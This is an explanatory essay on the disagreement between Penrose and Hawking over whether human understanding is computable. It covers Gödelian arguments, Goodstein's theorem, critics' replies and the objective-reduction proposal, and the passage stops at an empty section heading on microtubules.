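# Stephen Hawking and Roger Penrose on whether the human mind is computable

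## What did Penrose claim about minds and computers, and how does his argument run?

The British physicists Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) and Roger Penrose (born 1931) worked together on black holes and the origin of the universe, but disagreed about whether a computer could ever reproduce the human mind. Penrose holds that no computer could. He argues that a theorem of logic published by the mathematician Kurt Gödel in 1931 shows that human understanding cannot be computed, and that explaining that understanding will require undiscovered physics. Hawking rejected the argument, and his later warnings about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) assumed that a computer can in principle achieve whatever a brain can.

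Penrose first knew Hawking when Hawking was a graduate student at Cambridge. Their best-known joint work is a set of "singularity theorems", which show that under broad conditions general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts places where its own equations break down, inside collapsed stars and at the beginning of the universe. They shared the 1988 Wolf Prize in physics for this work.

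Penrose made his case about the mind in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (1996), he recalls that he was finally moved to write it by a BBC television programme in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and others made claims he thought outrageous. He restated the argument at greater length and answered critics in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In February 1995 he gave three Tanner Lectures at Cambridge. He explains in the first, *Space-time and Cosmology* (1995), that one lecture covers the physics of the large, one the physics of the small, and the third the mind, where the mismatch between the two kinds of physics becomes important.

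The lectures were published in 1997 as *The Large, the Small and the Human Mind*, which later appeared in paperback (Penrose, 2000). The book also includes replies from the philosophers of science Abner Shimony and Nancy Cartwright and from Hawking, whose chapter is titled "The objections of an unashamed reductionist", and ends with Penrose's response. The physicist Brian Josephson pointed out in a review, *On being 'dead-alive'* (Times Higher Education, 1997), that much of the material was already familiar from Penrose's two earlier books. The fullest version of the argument about computers is in *Shadows of the Mind*.

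### The claim

People who doubt that a computer could have a mind do not all doubt the same thing. *Shadows of the Mind* distinguishes four positions, which the philosopher David Chalmers lists in a commentary on the book, Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*:

- All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce conscious awareness.
- Awareness comes from the physical action of the brain. A computer could simulate that action, but the simulation would not itself be aware.
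- Awareness comes from physical action that a computer cannot even simulate properly.
- Neither physics nor any other science can explain awareness.

Penrose believes that no computer can simulate the brain's action. This is a stronger claim than that computers feel nothing. Someone who doubts only that computers have feelings can accept a machine that does mathematics as well as any human. Penrose cannot, at least in principle, because he thinks conscious understanding does something that no program does.

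Penrose applies his claim only to conscious understanding, not to everything the brain does. In a 2018 talk to a United Nations conference, he thought it very likely that AI would match the cerebellum, the region that takes over practised skills such as playing the piano (ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Opening Keynote* (2018) is a rough transcript). He argues from mathematics because there one can say exactly what a set of rules can and cannot do.

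### Computation and formal systems

A task is computable if a machine could carry it out by following a fixed set of rules, given unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing made this idea precise in the 1930s with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one step at a time. It can carry out any computation that an ordinary digital computer can. Faster chips, larger memories and different programming styles therefore do not change what is computable. A neural network that runs on a digital computer, for example, is still carrying out a computation.

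Some computations stop and others run for ever. The physicist Henry Stapp gives an example from number theory in *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, a short critique of Penrose. A computer searches for the smallest whole number that is not the sum of n squares, counting 0 as a square. For n = 3 the search stops at 7, because no three squares add up to 7. For n = 4 it never stops, because every whole number is the sum of four squares. Nobody could discover this by watching the computer, however long it ran, but Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved it in the eighteenth century.

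A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a machine to check every proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, the step from one number to the next, addition, and multiplication. It also has the principle of induction: if something is true of 0, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every whole number.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. But in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, the logician Solomon Feferman notes that if a system includes Peano arithmetic, consistency is enough to guarantee that any statement it proves of the form "this computation never stops" is true. He credits the observation to David Hilbert. Suppose such a system proves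 that a computation never stops, but the computation does stop. The system can also prove that it stops, by retracing the finite run of steps, and so it contradicts itself.

A computer can print out the theorems of any formal system one after another. Conversely, the statements that any computer prints out are the theorems of some formal system. Limits on formal systems therefore apply to computers too.

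### Gödel's theorem

Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, so that facts about proofs become facts about numbers. For any formal system F that contains some basic arithmetic, he could then write a sentence G of arithmetic that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G.

Suppose that F is consistent and proves G. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and F has enough arithmetic to prove that this particular string is a proof of G. F would then also prove that G has a proof, which amounts to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent, contradicting the assumption. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, which is exactly the condition for G to be true. So if F is consistent, G, the Gödel sentence of F, is true but unprovable in F.

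The philosopher Koellner (2018) stresses in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that the theorem covers both weak systems of arithmetic and the strongest systems of set theory. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The two results are closely related, because Peano arithmetic is enough to prove that G is true if and only if F is consistent. F is consistent exactly when a computer searching all its proofs for a contradiction would never stop.

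An outsider who knows that F is consistent can conclude that G is true. Without that knowledge, the outsider can conclude only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too.

### Lucas and Penrose

Gödel's theorem was used to argue against the machine view of the mind before Penrose's books. Koellner traces the idea to a 1956 article by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. The best-known early version is by the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, who gave it as a talk in 1959 and published it in 1961 as "Minds, Machines and Gödel". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas held that Gödel's first theorem shows that the human mind is not a Turing machine. In his argument, if someone proposes a particular machine as a model of the mind, that machine corresponds to a formal system with a Gödel sentence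 that the machine cannot prove. Lucas can see that the sentence is true, so he is not that machine. The same reasoning applies to any other machine someone might propose.

Penrose had reached a similar conclusion as a student. In a reply to critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1996) describes sitting in on a logic course at Cambridge in about 1952, while doing research in algebraic geometry. Until then he had been close to believing that the mind is a computer. He had also heard, and disliked, the idea that Gödel had found mathematical truths beyond the reach of human reason. The lecturer, a logician named Steen, showed him that Gödel's theorem instead gives a way to go beyond any set of rules, provided that one trusts the rules to begin with. Penrose concluded that understanding why rules work is more than following them.

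### The argument, step by step

Penrose's own version uses computations that never stop in place of sentences that have no proof.

1. Every program is a finite text, so one can put all the computations that act on a single whole number into a numbered list. Write C_q(n) for computation number q on the list, acting on the number n.
2. Let A be a procedure for finding out that computations never stop. It takes two numbers, q and n. A is sound: if A(q, n) stops, then C_q(n) never stops. A may overlook some endless computations, but it never gives a wrong verdict.
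3. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends on one number only, so it is itself somewhere on the list. Call its place k. For every n, then, A(n, n) is the same computation as C_k(n).
4. Now let n be k. A(k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k).
5. Suppose that A(k, k) stopped. Because A is sound, C_k(k) would never stop. But the two are one computation, and it cannot both stop and run for ever. So A(k, k) does not stop.
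6. It follows that C_k(k) never stops. A cannot establish this, because A would have to stop in order to do so, and A(k, k) runs for ever.

Feferman states all of this as a theorem and describes it as a variant of Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a computation stops.

If the missing verdict is added to A, the enlarged procedure is also sound and also on the list, so it misses a new case. Turing showed in 1939 that if one keeps extending Peano arithmetic in this way, through infinitely many stages and beyond, the extensions together prove every true statement of the form "this computation never stops". But no algorithm fixed in advance can direct the whole series of extensions, as Feferman and Penrose agree.

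Penrose now applies the theorem to people. Suppose A contained every method mathematicians use to find out that computations never stop, and that they knew A and knew it was sound. They could then go through the six steps and conclude that C_k(k) never stops. A cannot reach that conclusion, so it does not contain all their methods, which contradicts the assumption. Penrose infers that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" when they find out what is true.

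A procedure is "knowably" sound if it is sound and the people who use it can recognise that it is. The conclusion therefore leaves open that mathematicians follow a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound, or that their algorithm is not quite sound. With this qualification, the result is hard to dispute. Chalmers, who rejects Penrose's larger claim, thinks that this result "seems to be correct" and that it poses no threat to AI so far. Penrose said in 1996 that none of his nine critics had disputed it.

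### An example: Goodstein's theorem

The 2000 edition of *The Large, the Small and the Human Mind* includes an appendix on a theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944. It gives some idea of what Penrose means by seeing beyond a set of rules.

Take a whole number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, writing any exponents in the same way. Change every 2 to a 3, then subtract 1. Write the new number in powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, and subtract 1 again. Continue, raising the base by one each time.

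The sequence starting from 3 is short: 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. In base 2, the first term is 2 + 1, which becomes 3 + 1, or 4, and subtracting 1 gives 3. In base 3 this is written as 3, which becomes 4, and subtracting 1 gives 3 again. From then on the number is smaller than the base, so changing the base has no effect and each step only subtracts 1.

Starting from 4, the numbers shoot up:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
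|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2 × 5² + 2 × 5 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2 × 6² + 6 + 5 | ω² × 2 + ω + 5 |

The sequence keeps growing for an enormous time but also ends at 0, after roughly 3 × 2^402,653,211 steps. That number has more than 121 million digits, so no computer could follow the sequence from 4 to its end. In his 2018 talk, Penrose compared the change of base, which makes huge leaps, to the hare, and subtracting 1, which always wins, to the tortoise.

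The last column of the table gives each number in the sequence an ordinal, found by replacing the base with ω, the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity: after 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω + 1, and eventually ω × 2, ω², ω^ω and more. Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller, so the ordinals keep falling even while the numbers grow. A decreasing sequence of ordinals must end after finitely many steps, however high it starts, so every Goodstein sequence ends at 0.

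In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove that the sequence ends for every starting number. It can prove this for any single starting number, such as 4, because a finite calculation shows that the sequence ends, though in most cases that calculation is far too long to write down.

Goodstein's theorem illustrates Penrose's point well, because a reader can follow the argument about ordinals and see that it goes beyond ordinary induction. It is weaker as evidence about computers. One particular set of rules cannot prove the theorem, but a stronger formal system, such as standard set theory, proves it easily, and a machine can check that proof line by line. Penrose's conclusion requires a kind of understanding that no set of rules can capture.

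### From "not knowably sound" to "not computable"

Gödel himself did not think that his theorem was enough to show that the mind is not a computer. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof could ever settle. Koellner shows that one can prove this either/or claim rigorously once the assumptions about proof and truth are explicit. Gödel believed that the mind does surpass any machine, but he did not claim to have proved it.

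Penrose relies largely on plausibility to go further than Gödel. He grants that mathematicians might be following an algorithm too complicated for them to know, an unsound one, or one they know without realising it is theirs. In his 1996 reply, he calls these "logical possibilities" and asks whether they are plausible explanations.

Penrose argues against the unknowable algorithm by questioning how it could have evolved. It would have to deal correctly with questions beyond standard set theory, since mathematicians can apply Gödel's method to that system too. Our remote ancestors had no use for such an ability. He illustrates this with a cartoon in which early humans build houses and mammoth traps while a tiger prepares to pounce on a mathematician. He says natural selection could well have favoured a general capacity to understand, and mathematics came with it. This argument counts against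 a special-purpose algorithm for advanced mathematics. It has less force against a computable general ability to learn, which could have evolved for other reasons and turned out to be useful in mathematics.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested that the brain uses "bottom-up" algorithms, which improve through experience and have no fixed method for any one problem. Penrose replies that if people could know the mechanisms of learning, they could construct a formal system equivalent to the results, and Gödel's theorem would apply to that system.

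Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, but he argues that this does not make their reasoning unsound. They can correct their mistakes, and doing so presupposes a standard that they can perceive. He adds that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the sciences that depend on it would be undermined too. *Shadows of the Mind* also gives a second, more intricate argument, which Penrose hoped would close the gap by logic. Logicians have contested both arguments.

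### From "not computable" to new physics

Penrose, who describes himself as a thoroughly rationalist atheist at the time of Steen's lectures, treats the mind as physical. In his view, the brain obeys the same laws as everything else, so if understanding is not computable, some physical process in the brain must not be computable either.

Known physics does not seem to offer a process that no computer could simulate. Computers can follow the equations of general relativity closely enough to predict the signal from two black holes spiralling together. They can also follow the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum systems change over time. The exception is measurement, when a quantum system that has been in several states at once yields a single result. Standard theory treats the result as random. Penrose suspects that it instead follows a law whose outcome no computer could work out.

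A process can follow a law and still not be computable, and mathematics has clear examples. In his tenth problem, David Hilbert asked for a general method of telling whether an equation of a certain kind has whole-number solutions. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this, although each equation either has solutions or has none. Penrose imagines a toy universe whose next state depends on the answers to such questions, so that its future would be completely fixed but no computer could predict it.

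A quantum computer would not supply the non-computable process Penrose needs, because it performs only computable tasks, though some of them faster than an ordinary computer. Penrose looks instead to a future theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity. In that theory, gravity would reduce a quantum system's alternative states to a single result, a process he calls objective reduction. He thinks the brain uses this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside its cells.

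This last step is a conditional argument. If understanding is not computable, the brain is wholly physical, and all known physical processes are either computable or merely random, then there is physics still to discover. The reasoning is valid, but the first premise is only as strong as the Gödelian argument it comes from. The new theory does not exist yet, and Penrose called it "something for the distant future".

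## Did Hawking answer the argument from Gödel's theorem?

Hawking answered it only in part. He discusses Gödel's theorem for about a page of his chapter in *The Large, the Small and the Human Mind*, mostly through arguments about earthworms and evolution, neither of which refutes Penrose. But he ends by saying that we have no knowably sound procedure for finding proofs, and philosophers and logicians have developed a similar point into the main objection to Penrose's argument.

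The chapter also appears in the book's Spanish translation, Penrose (2024), *Lo grande lo pequeno y la mente humana*. Hawking says there that he prefers to talk about intelligence, because people can measure it from outside, and that he sees no reason why a computer could not simulate it. He concedes that computers could not yet simulate human intelligence, as Penrose had shown with a chess problem. He then argues as follows:

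- Penrose admits that no dividing line separates human from animal intelligence, so it is enough to consider an earthworm.
- A computer could undoubtedly simulate an earthworm's brain. Gödel's theorem is irrelevant here, because earthworms do not worry about statements of the form "this computation never stops".
- Human brains presumably evolved from earthworm brains by natural selection. What it favoured was the ability to escape enemies and reproduce, "not the ability to do mathematics", so the theorem is again irrelevant.
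- People can also use the intelligence they need for survival to construct proofs, but this is hard and complicated work, and they certainly have no knowably sound procedure for it.

Penrose replies at the end of the book that his use of Gödel's theorem meets Hawking's own test, because it concerns what a mind can do, which others can measure from outside. On this subject, then, both men were asking whether a computer could match human performance.

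### The earthworm

Even if no sharp line separates worms from people, and a computer can simulate a worm, it does not follow that a computer can simulate a person. People can talk and their distant ancestors could not, although no sharp line separates them either.

Penrose can also place non-computable physics in simple animals, since worms have microtubules too. In his reply to Shimony in the same book, he suggests that every instance of objective reduction involves a minuscule element of mentality. This element becomes significant only in a highly organised structure such as a brain, where quantum effects link many parts together. On this view, the non-computable ingredient could have been present from the start and become more important as brains evolved. Penrose tells Hawking that he does not know whether earthworms share the capacity to understand, but he is sure that elephants, dogs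 and squirrels do.

This defence is consistent but has little evidence for it. Penrose's argument for non-computability comes from mathematics, which squirrels don't do. He extends the conclusion to them because he thinks their understanding is the same kind as ours.

Hawking's premise about the worm was a prediction. Most attempts to simulate a whole nervous system have used the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and much simpler than an earthworm. Its usual form has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. The map alone was not enough to reproduce the worm's behaviour, because it does not show how strong each connection is or how each neuron responds. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a model that joins 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body. Their virtual worm zigzagged towards a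 target much as a real one does.

In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain, using a wiring map and a very simple model of each neuron. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons respond and help to start feeding. Both projects reproduced only particular behaviours or circuits.

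These results favour Hawking, because the models produced them without any new physics. But even a perfect match with an animal's behaviour would not prove that the animal is computable, because a program can reproduce any finite record of behaviour simply by storing it. A good simulation would make non-computable physics unnecessary for explaining the worm, without ruling it out.

### Evolution

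Penrose agrees with Hawking that natural selection did not favour mathematical skill as such. If it had, he says, we would be trapped in a "Gödelian straitjacket". He thinks it favoured a general capacity to understand, which people could later apply to mathematics.

Hawking took a similar view of physics. In a passage from *A Briefer History of Time* (2005), which Stafforini quotes in *Debunking arguments*, Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow consider whether our reasoning is fit to find a complete theory of the universe. They expect the abilities natural selection gave us to be valid in that search too, even though the theory may do little for our survival.

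The disagreement is therefore about whether this general capacity is computable, and its evolutionary history does not settle that. Gödel's theorem limits what a computable procedure can prove about numbers, whatever the procedure evolved to do, so it would apply to a computable brain that evolved to escape predators. Hawking cannot dismiss the theorem on the ground that our ancestors had no use for mathematics.

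Penrose's appeal to generality has the same weakness. If general understanding is computable, then some formal system contains every theorem about numbers that it could ever prove, so it is still bound by that system's limits. In his 1996 reply to critics, Penrose calls the capacity that selection favoured a "non-specific non-computational quality". He calls it non-computational because of his Gödelian argument, and the appeal to evolution gives that claim no further support.

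### Mistakes

Penrose can accept Hawking's last remark almost word for word, since it matches his own conclusion about mathematicians. He treats it as a step towards showing that they do not use an algorithm at all. Hawking thinks it removes the problem, because Gödel's theorem has nothing to contradict if there is no knowably sound procedure.

Hawking may mean that our procedures make mistakes, or only that nobody can establish that they make none. He does not say which, but his comment about hard and complicated work suggests that he means they make mistakes.

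Turing had already made that point in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, where he said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. He added that the theorems about the limits of machines do not show how much intelligence a machine might display if it is not claimed to be infallible. In 1950 he also objected that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits.

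In *Penrose is Wrong*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995) uses the argument from error against *Shadows of the Mind*. He cites Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. He also objects to the idea of "unassailable" mathematical truth, on which Penrose relies. It would have to be informal, since no formal system could capture it, yet guaranteed to be accurate, and McDermott does not see how it could be both.

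Penrose answers that it is impossible only if every guarantee has to be computational, which is the point in dispute. He adds that Kempe's mistake could be corrected, like others, and that Kempe's work even supplied an important ingredient of the successful 1976 proof. Penrose accepts that real mathematicians might conceivably be computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but he asks how they could then come so close to that ideal.

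In 1965, Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently described a computable way to approach such an ideal. For example, a program can try to determine whether a given computation ever stops by first answering "never", then running the computation and changing its answer if the computation stops. It makes at most one mistake per question, and its final answer is always right, although no algorithm can answer all these questions correctly the first time. But the program cannot tell whether an answer of "never" is final. Fallible machines can therefore get closer to the truth than infallible ones, as Turing suggested, but they lose the certainty that Penrose attributes to mathematicians.

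Penrose also tries to remove mathematicians' errors from the argument. In *Shadows of the Mind* he imagines a community of robot mathematicians and argues that only a finite number of their statements matter. He says only a kind of "conspiracy" could prevent every computable procedure from weeding out the errors in a finite set. Such a procedure certainly exists, because a program could contain a list of the errors. But the robots would also have to recognise that the list was complete before they could use Gödel's theorem against themselves.

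### Being sound without being able to know it

Putnam pointed to this gap in a review of *Shadows of the Mind*. Shimony, in his chapter of Penrose's book, summarises Putnam's objection: a program might simulate human mathematical ability without being provably sound, or it might be too complex for a human mind to understand in practice. Penrose called Putnam's criticisms a travesty and said he had dealt with these points in *Shadows*. Shimony sympathised with much of Penrose's project but was not convinced, though he said he did not know enough proof theory to judge reliably.

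Chalmers develops the objection while granting that human reasoning is basically sound. If unsoundness were the only flaw in Penrose's argument, he says, we could see the truth of Gödel sentences only because our reasoning was faulty, which he finds implausible. He proposes instead that a sound formal system F captures our reasoning, but that we cannot establish that F is sound.

Penrose argues that we could establish it by inspecting F. We would see that its axioms were true, and we would hardly rely on rules of inference that we found fundamentally dubious. Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain itself, too complicated for anyone to check by inspection.

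Penrose's argument would still fail if brain scans revealed which system F describes someone's reasoning and that person concluded that F was sound. The person would have used information from outside F, and Gödel's theorem does not rule out using such information to prove what F cannot. The contradiction Penrose needs arises only if F can derive the conclusion without outside information.

Gödel had considered the same possibility. He could not rule out a sound "theorem-proving machine" that captured human mathematical understanding, though no human could perceive that it was sound. People might even discover such a machine empirically. Penrose considers this very far-fetched. He finds it equally hard to see how AI researchers could build such a machine and how evolution could have produced it.

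If the machine exists, then some true statement about whole numbers is beyond any human proof. For example, some equation would have no whole-number solutions, but nobody could ever prove that. Gödel concluded in 1951 that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are unprovable truths of this kind. Penrose himself says that, in these terms, the machine's existence does not seem "at all out of the question".

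Later work in logic supports the objection. William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved in 2000, that one can consistently combine standard principles of knowledge and arithmetic with the claim that the knower knows it is a Turing machine, though the knower cannot know which one. Gödel's theorem and those principles therefore do not rule out that people are Turing machines, although the result does not show that they are.

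One can reject Penrose's argument without believing that the mind is a computer. Feferman found a computational model of the mind implausible, yet suggested that Penrose's efforts to prove the point with Gödel's theorem were "largely wasted". Penrose says many people find the simple version of the argument persuasive, and some told him that the long defence in *Shadows of the Mind* only weakened it. He complains, with some justice, that many critics assume the argument is flawed before they look for the flaw. The human mind could be an unknowable machine, but nobody has shown that it is.

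### Penrose's second argument

Penrose's second argument in *Shadows of the Mind* is meant to exclude this possibility. It does not require anyone to inspect F and see that it is sound. "I am F" is shorthand here for "F captures every method of mathematical proof that is accessible to me". The mathematician in the argument reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
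3. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so if I am F, then F′ is sound.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just worked out that it is true, using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F. F′ is supposed to contain everything that I can work out in this way.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

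Chalmers considers this argument much better than the earlier one and free of the obvious flaws of other Gödelian arguments. In his version, the mathematician has to know "I am F". Even then, the conclusion would threaten AI, because nobody could discover by experiment which system they were without falling into contradiction. Penrose replies that the mathematician only has to suppose "I am F", which makes the conclusion even stronger.

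Chalmers thinks the error is in step 2, which assumes that we know we are sound. He shows that this assumption leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about computers. His argument adapts a result by the logician Martin Löb, at Daryl McCullough's suggestion. He considers a reasoner that can do ordinary arithmetic and draw logical consequences, is aware of its own beliefs, and is certain that those beliefs are consistent.

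Gödel's method can produce a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G". The reasoner can work out that if it believed G, it would believe that it believed G. It would also believe that it did not, because that is what G means, so its beliefs would be inconsistent. Since it is certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe G. But this conclusion amounts to G, so the reasoner now believes G, and its beliefs are inconsistent.

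This reasoning does not depend on the reasoner being a computer. Chalmers concludes that Penrose rejected the wrong assumption, because we may be sound but cannot know it unassailably.

Penrose answers that a reasoner can trust itself if it restricts what it asserts. He imagines a reasoner that asserts every true statement of the form "this computation never stops", and nothing false. It can privately believe that all its assertions are true. Since G does not have that form, the reasoner never has to assert it, and no contradiction follows. Penrose says he restricted his own argument in this way.

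His example is consistent, but no computer could be such a reasoner, because no algorithm can produce all the true statements of this form without also producing false ones. If the reasoner is a known computer program, the restriction does not prevent the contradiction. "I never assert G" then means that a search through the program's output will never find G. This is a statement that a computation never stops, so G has the required form.

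The dispute therefore depends on whether people have the certainty that step 2 requires. Penrose thinks they do, because the point of a proof is to make people believe its conclusion. But a computable mathematician could also be confident in its methods, provided it did not use that confidence as a premise in its proofs, so our ordinary trust in mathematics does not show whether we are computable.

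Koellner examined the second argument in the sequel to his 2018 paper. He used a formal theory that can apply the notions of truth and provability to statements that are themselves about truth and provability, as the argument requires. Penrose's argument fails in that theory, which can neither prove nor refute that the mind surpasses every machine.

### Gödel and the end of physics

Hawking returned to the theorem in a 2002 lecture, "Gödel and the End of Physics", but applied it to physics rather than the mind. He had once hoped for an ultimate theory of the universe with a finite number of principles. He now doubted that one was possible, and said he was glad that the search would never end.

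Hawking's first reason was that if a physical theory is a mathematical model, and some mathematical questions have no proof either way, then the theory cannot predict the answers to some physical questions. In his example, asking whether every even number of wooden blocks, from four upwards, can be split into two piles that each contain a prime number is the same as asking whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. His second reason was that physicists and their models are part of the universe that the models describe. A theory of everything therefore refers to itself, as Gödel's sentence does, and he expected it to be either inconsistent or incomplete.

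Gödel's theorem made Penrose hopeful about the powers of human reason. Hawking thought the theorem's limit on what can be proved applied to human theorists as well, though he too welcomed the result.

The lecture does not strengthen his reply to Penrose, and its conclusion goes further than the theorem does. A finite set of laws could completely describe how everything behaves from one moment to the next and still leave some questions about the long run undecidable. For example, the rules of a Turing machine can fit on a single page, but no algorithm can tell in every case whether the machine will stop.

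## Why did Hawking reject Penrose's physics of consciousness?

Hawking thought Penrose had invented a physical process to solve a problem that quantum theory does not have, and then used it to explain consciousness without showing how the two are connected. He attributed their disagreement partly to a difference in outlook. Penrose, he wrote, was a Platonist who believed that a unique world of ideas describes a unique physical reality. Hawking was a positivist who regarded physical theories as mathematical models that people construct, judged them by their predictions, and thought it made no sense to ask whether they correspond to reality. His chapter and Penrose's reply also appear in the Russian translation of the 1997 book, Hoking, Penrouz and colleagues (2008), *Bolshoe, maloe i chelovecheskiy razum*.

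Hawking took the same view of time. In a passage from 2001 that McGinn quotes in *Stephen Hawking*, he wrote that a positivist cannot say what time actually is, but can describe a good mathematical model of it and work out what it predicts.

Like Penrose, Hawking thought of the brain as a physical system, since he believed that biology reduces to chemistry, and chemistry to physics. They disagreed about whether known physics is enough to explain consciousness.

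### Schrödinger's cat

The disagreement was already clear in lectures Hawking and Penrose gave at Cambridge in 1994, published as *The Nature of Space and Time* (1996). Penrose described a version of Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment in which a photon hits a half-silvered mirror and, if it passes through, a detector fires a gun that kills a cat. According to the Schrödinger equation, the photon both passes through and bounces off, so the cat ends up in a superposition of alive and dead. Because nobody ever sees such a cat, Penrose concluded that the equation must fail for large objects.

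Hawking was not troubled. "Reality is not a quality you can test with litmus paper," he said, adding that quantum theory predicts the results of measurements very successfully. Penrose answered that his realism mattered here, rather than his Platonism. He compared the debate to the one between Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr about 70 years earlier, with himself as Einstein and Hawking as Bohr.

Penrose's case for changing quantum theory also drew on Hawking's work. Hawking had discovered that black holes radiate and eventually disappear, and in 1994 both men believed that this destroys information about whatever fell in, so that different pasts would lead to the same future. Penrose proposed that quantum measurement offsets this loss, because a single past can lead to several futures when a measurement occurs. Hawking rejected any physical process of this kind, and any link between it and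 quantum gravity or consciousness: "That sounds like magic to me, not science." In 2004 he changed his mind and concluded that black holes preserve information. If he was right, there is no loss for Penrose's process to offset.

### Objective reduction

Objective reduction starts from general relativity, in which mass curves space and time. An object in two places at once would therefore produce a superposition of two different space-times. Penrose suggests that such a superposition is unstable and decays into one of the two by itself, much as a radioactive nucleus decays. He estimates its average lifetime as

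τ ≈ ħ/E,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. To find E, one subtracts the distribution of mass in one state from the distribution in the other and calculates the gravitational self-energy of the difference. For a solid ball in two places, this is the energy needed to pull two copies of the ball apart against their mutual gravity, starting from the same position. If the ball has mass m and radius R, and the two places are far apart compared with its size, then E = 6Gm²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant.

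A water droplet with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre would stay in superposition for a little under a tenth of a second. E grows as the fifth power of a droplet's radius, so a droplet ten times wider would last less than a millionth of a second, and one ten times narrower about two hours. A single electron or atom would stay in superposition so long that standard quantum theory would work well for it, while a cat's superposition would collapse almost at once.

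Hawking objected that, according to accepted theories, the slight warping of space-time by small objects does not stop quantum states from evolving in the usual way. He added that Penrose had no detailed theory for calculating when a collapse should happen. Penrose's formula gives only an estimate, based on an analogy with unstable particles, and the result depends on how finely one assumes the mass is spread out.

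Hawking also thought that decoherence already explains why we never see Schrödinger's cat both alive and dead. Air molecules and light interact differently with a live cat and a dead one, and these interactions quickly make it impossible in practice to detect any interference between the two states. Penrose had said that the collapse he proposed would be hard to distinguish from this effect. Hawking replied that, in that case, decoherence is enough and gravity is unnecessary.

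Penrose answered that decoherence hides the superposition without removing it. After decoherence, physicists describe the cat with a density matrix, a table from which they can calculate the probability of every measurement. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the table is the same for two quite different situations:

- The cat is either alive or dead, with a 50% chance of each.
- The cat is in one of two superpositions, "alive plus dead" or "alive minus dead", with a 50% chance of each.

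The table therefore cannot explain why people only ever find the cat alive or dead. Abner Shimony, who criticised much else in the book, agreed with Penrose that this is a real problem. Hawking could reply that a theory need only give the right probabilities. But positivism gives him no reason to reject objective reduction before it is tested, since the proposal predicts that large superpositions collapse even when nothing disturbs them. Penrose was puzzled that a positivist would treat the Schrödinger equation as beyond revision, when Newton's very accurate theory of gravity had turned out to be an approximation to Einstein's.

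### Why random collapse is not enough

Even if gravity does cause collapse, Penrose also needs the collapse to be non-computable. His Gödelian argument is meant to show that understanding does what no computation can, and a random process would not help with that. Suppose a computer that tosses coins gives the right answer to a question more than half the time. An ordinary computer can find that answer without tossing coins. It can work through the possible sequences of tosses until those leading to one answer have a total probability of more than half, and that answer is the right one.

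That is why Penrose wants collapse to follow a non-computable law. In a passage that Plotnitsky (1997) quotes in *Penrose's Triangles*, Penrose admits that it is "quite a tall order" to find new physics that is non-computable and also matters to the brain. The formula τ ≈ ħ/E does not provide such physics, because a computer can calculate the lifetime and the formula does not determine which state survives.

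The law would also have to agree with the probabilities of standard quantum theory, which experiments have confirmed very accurately. This is possible in principle. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number whose binary digits pass every computable test of randomness yet contain the information needed to tell which computations stop. But Penrose has not explained how collapses in the brain could carry such information, or how neurons could use it.

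Penrose has become less sure that a law that is fully determined but not computable would be enough for conscious understanding. In a 2017 Nautilus interview, *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute*, he said that it probably needs something deeper.

### Microtubules

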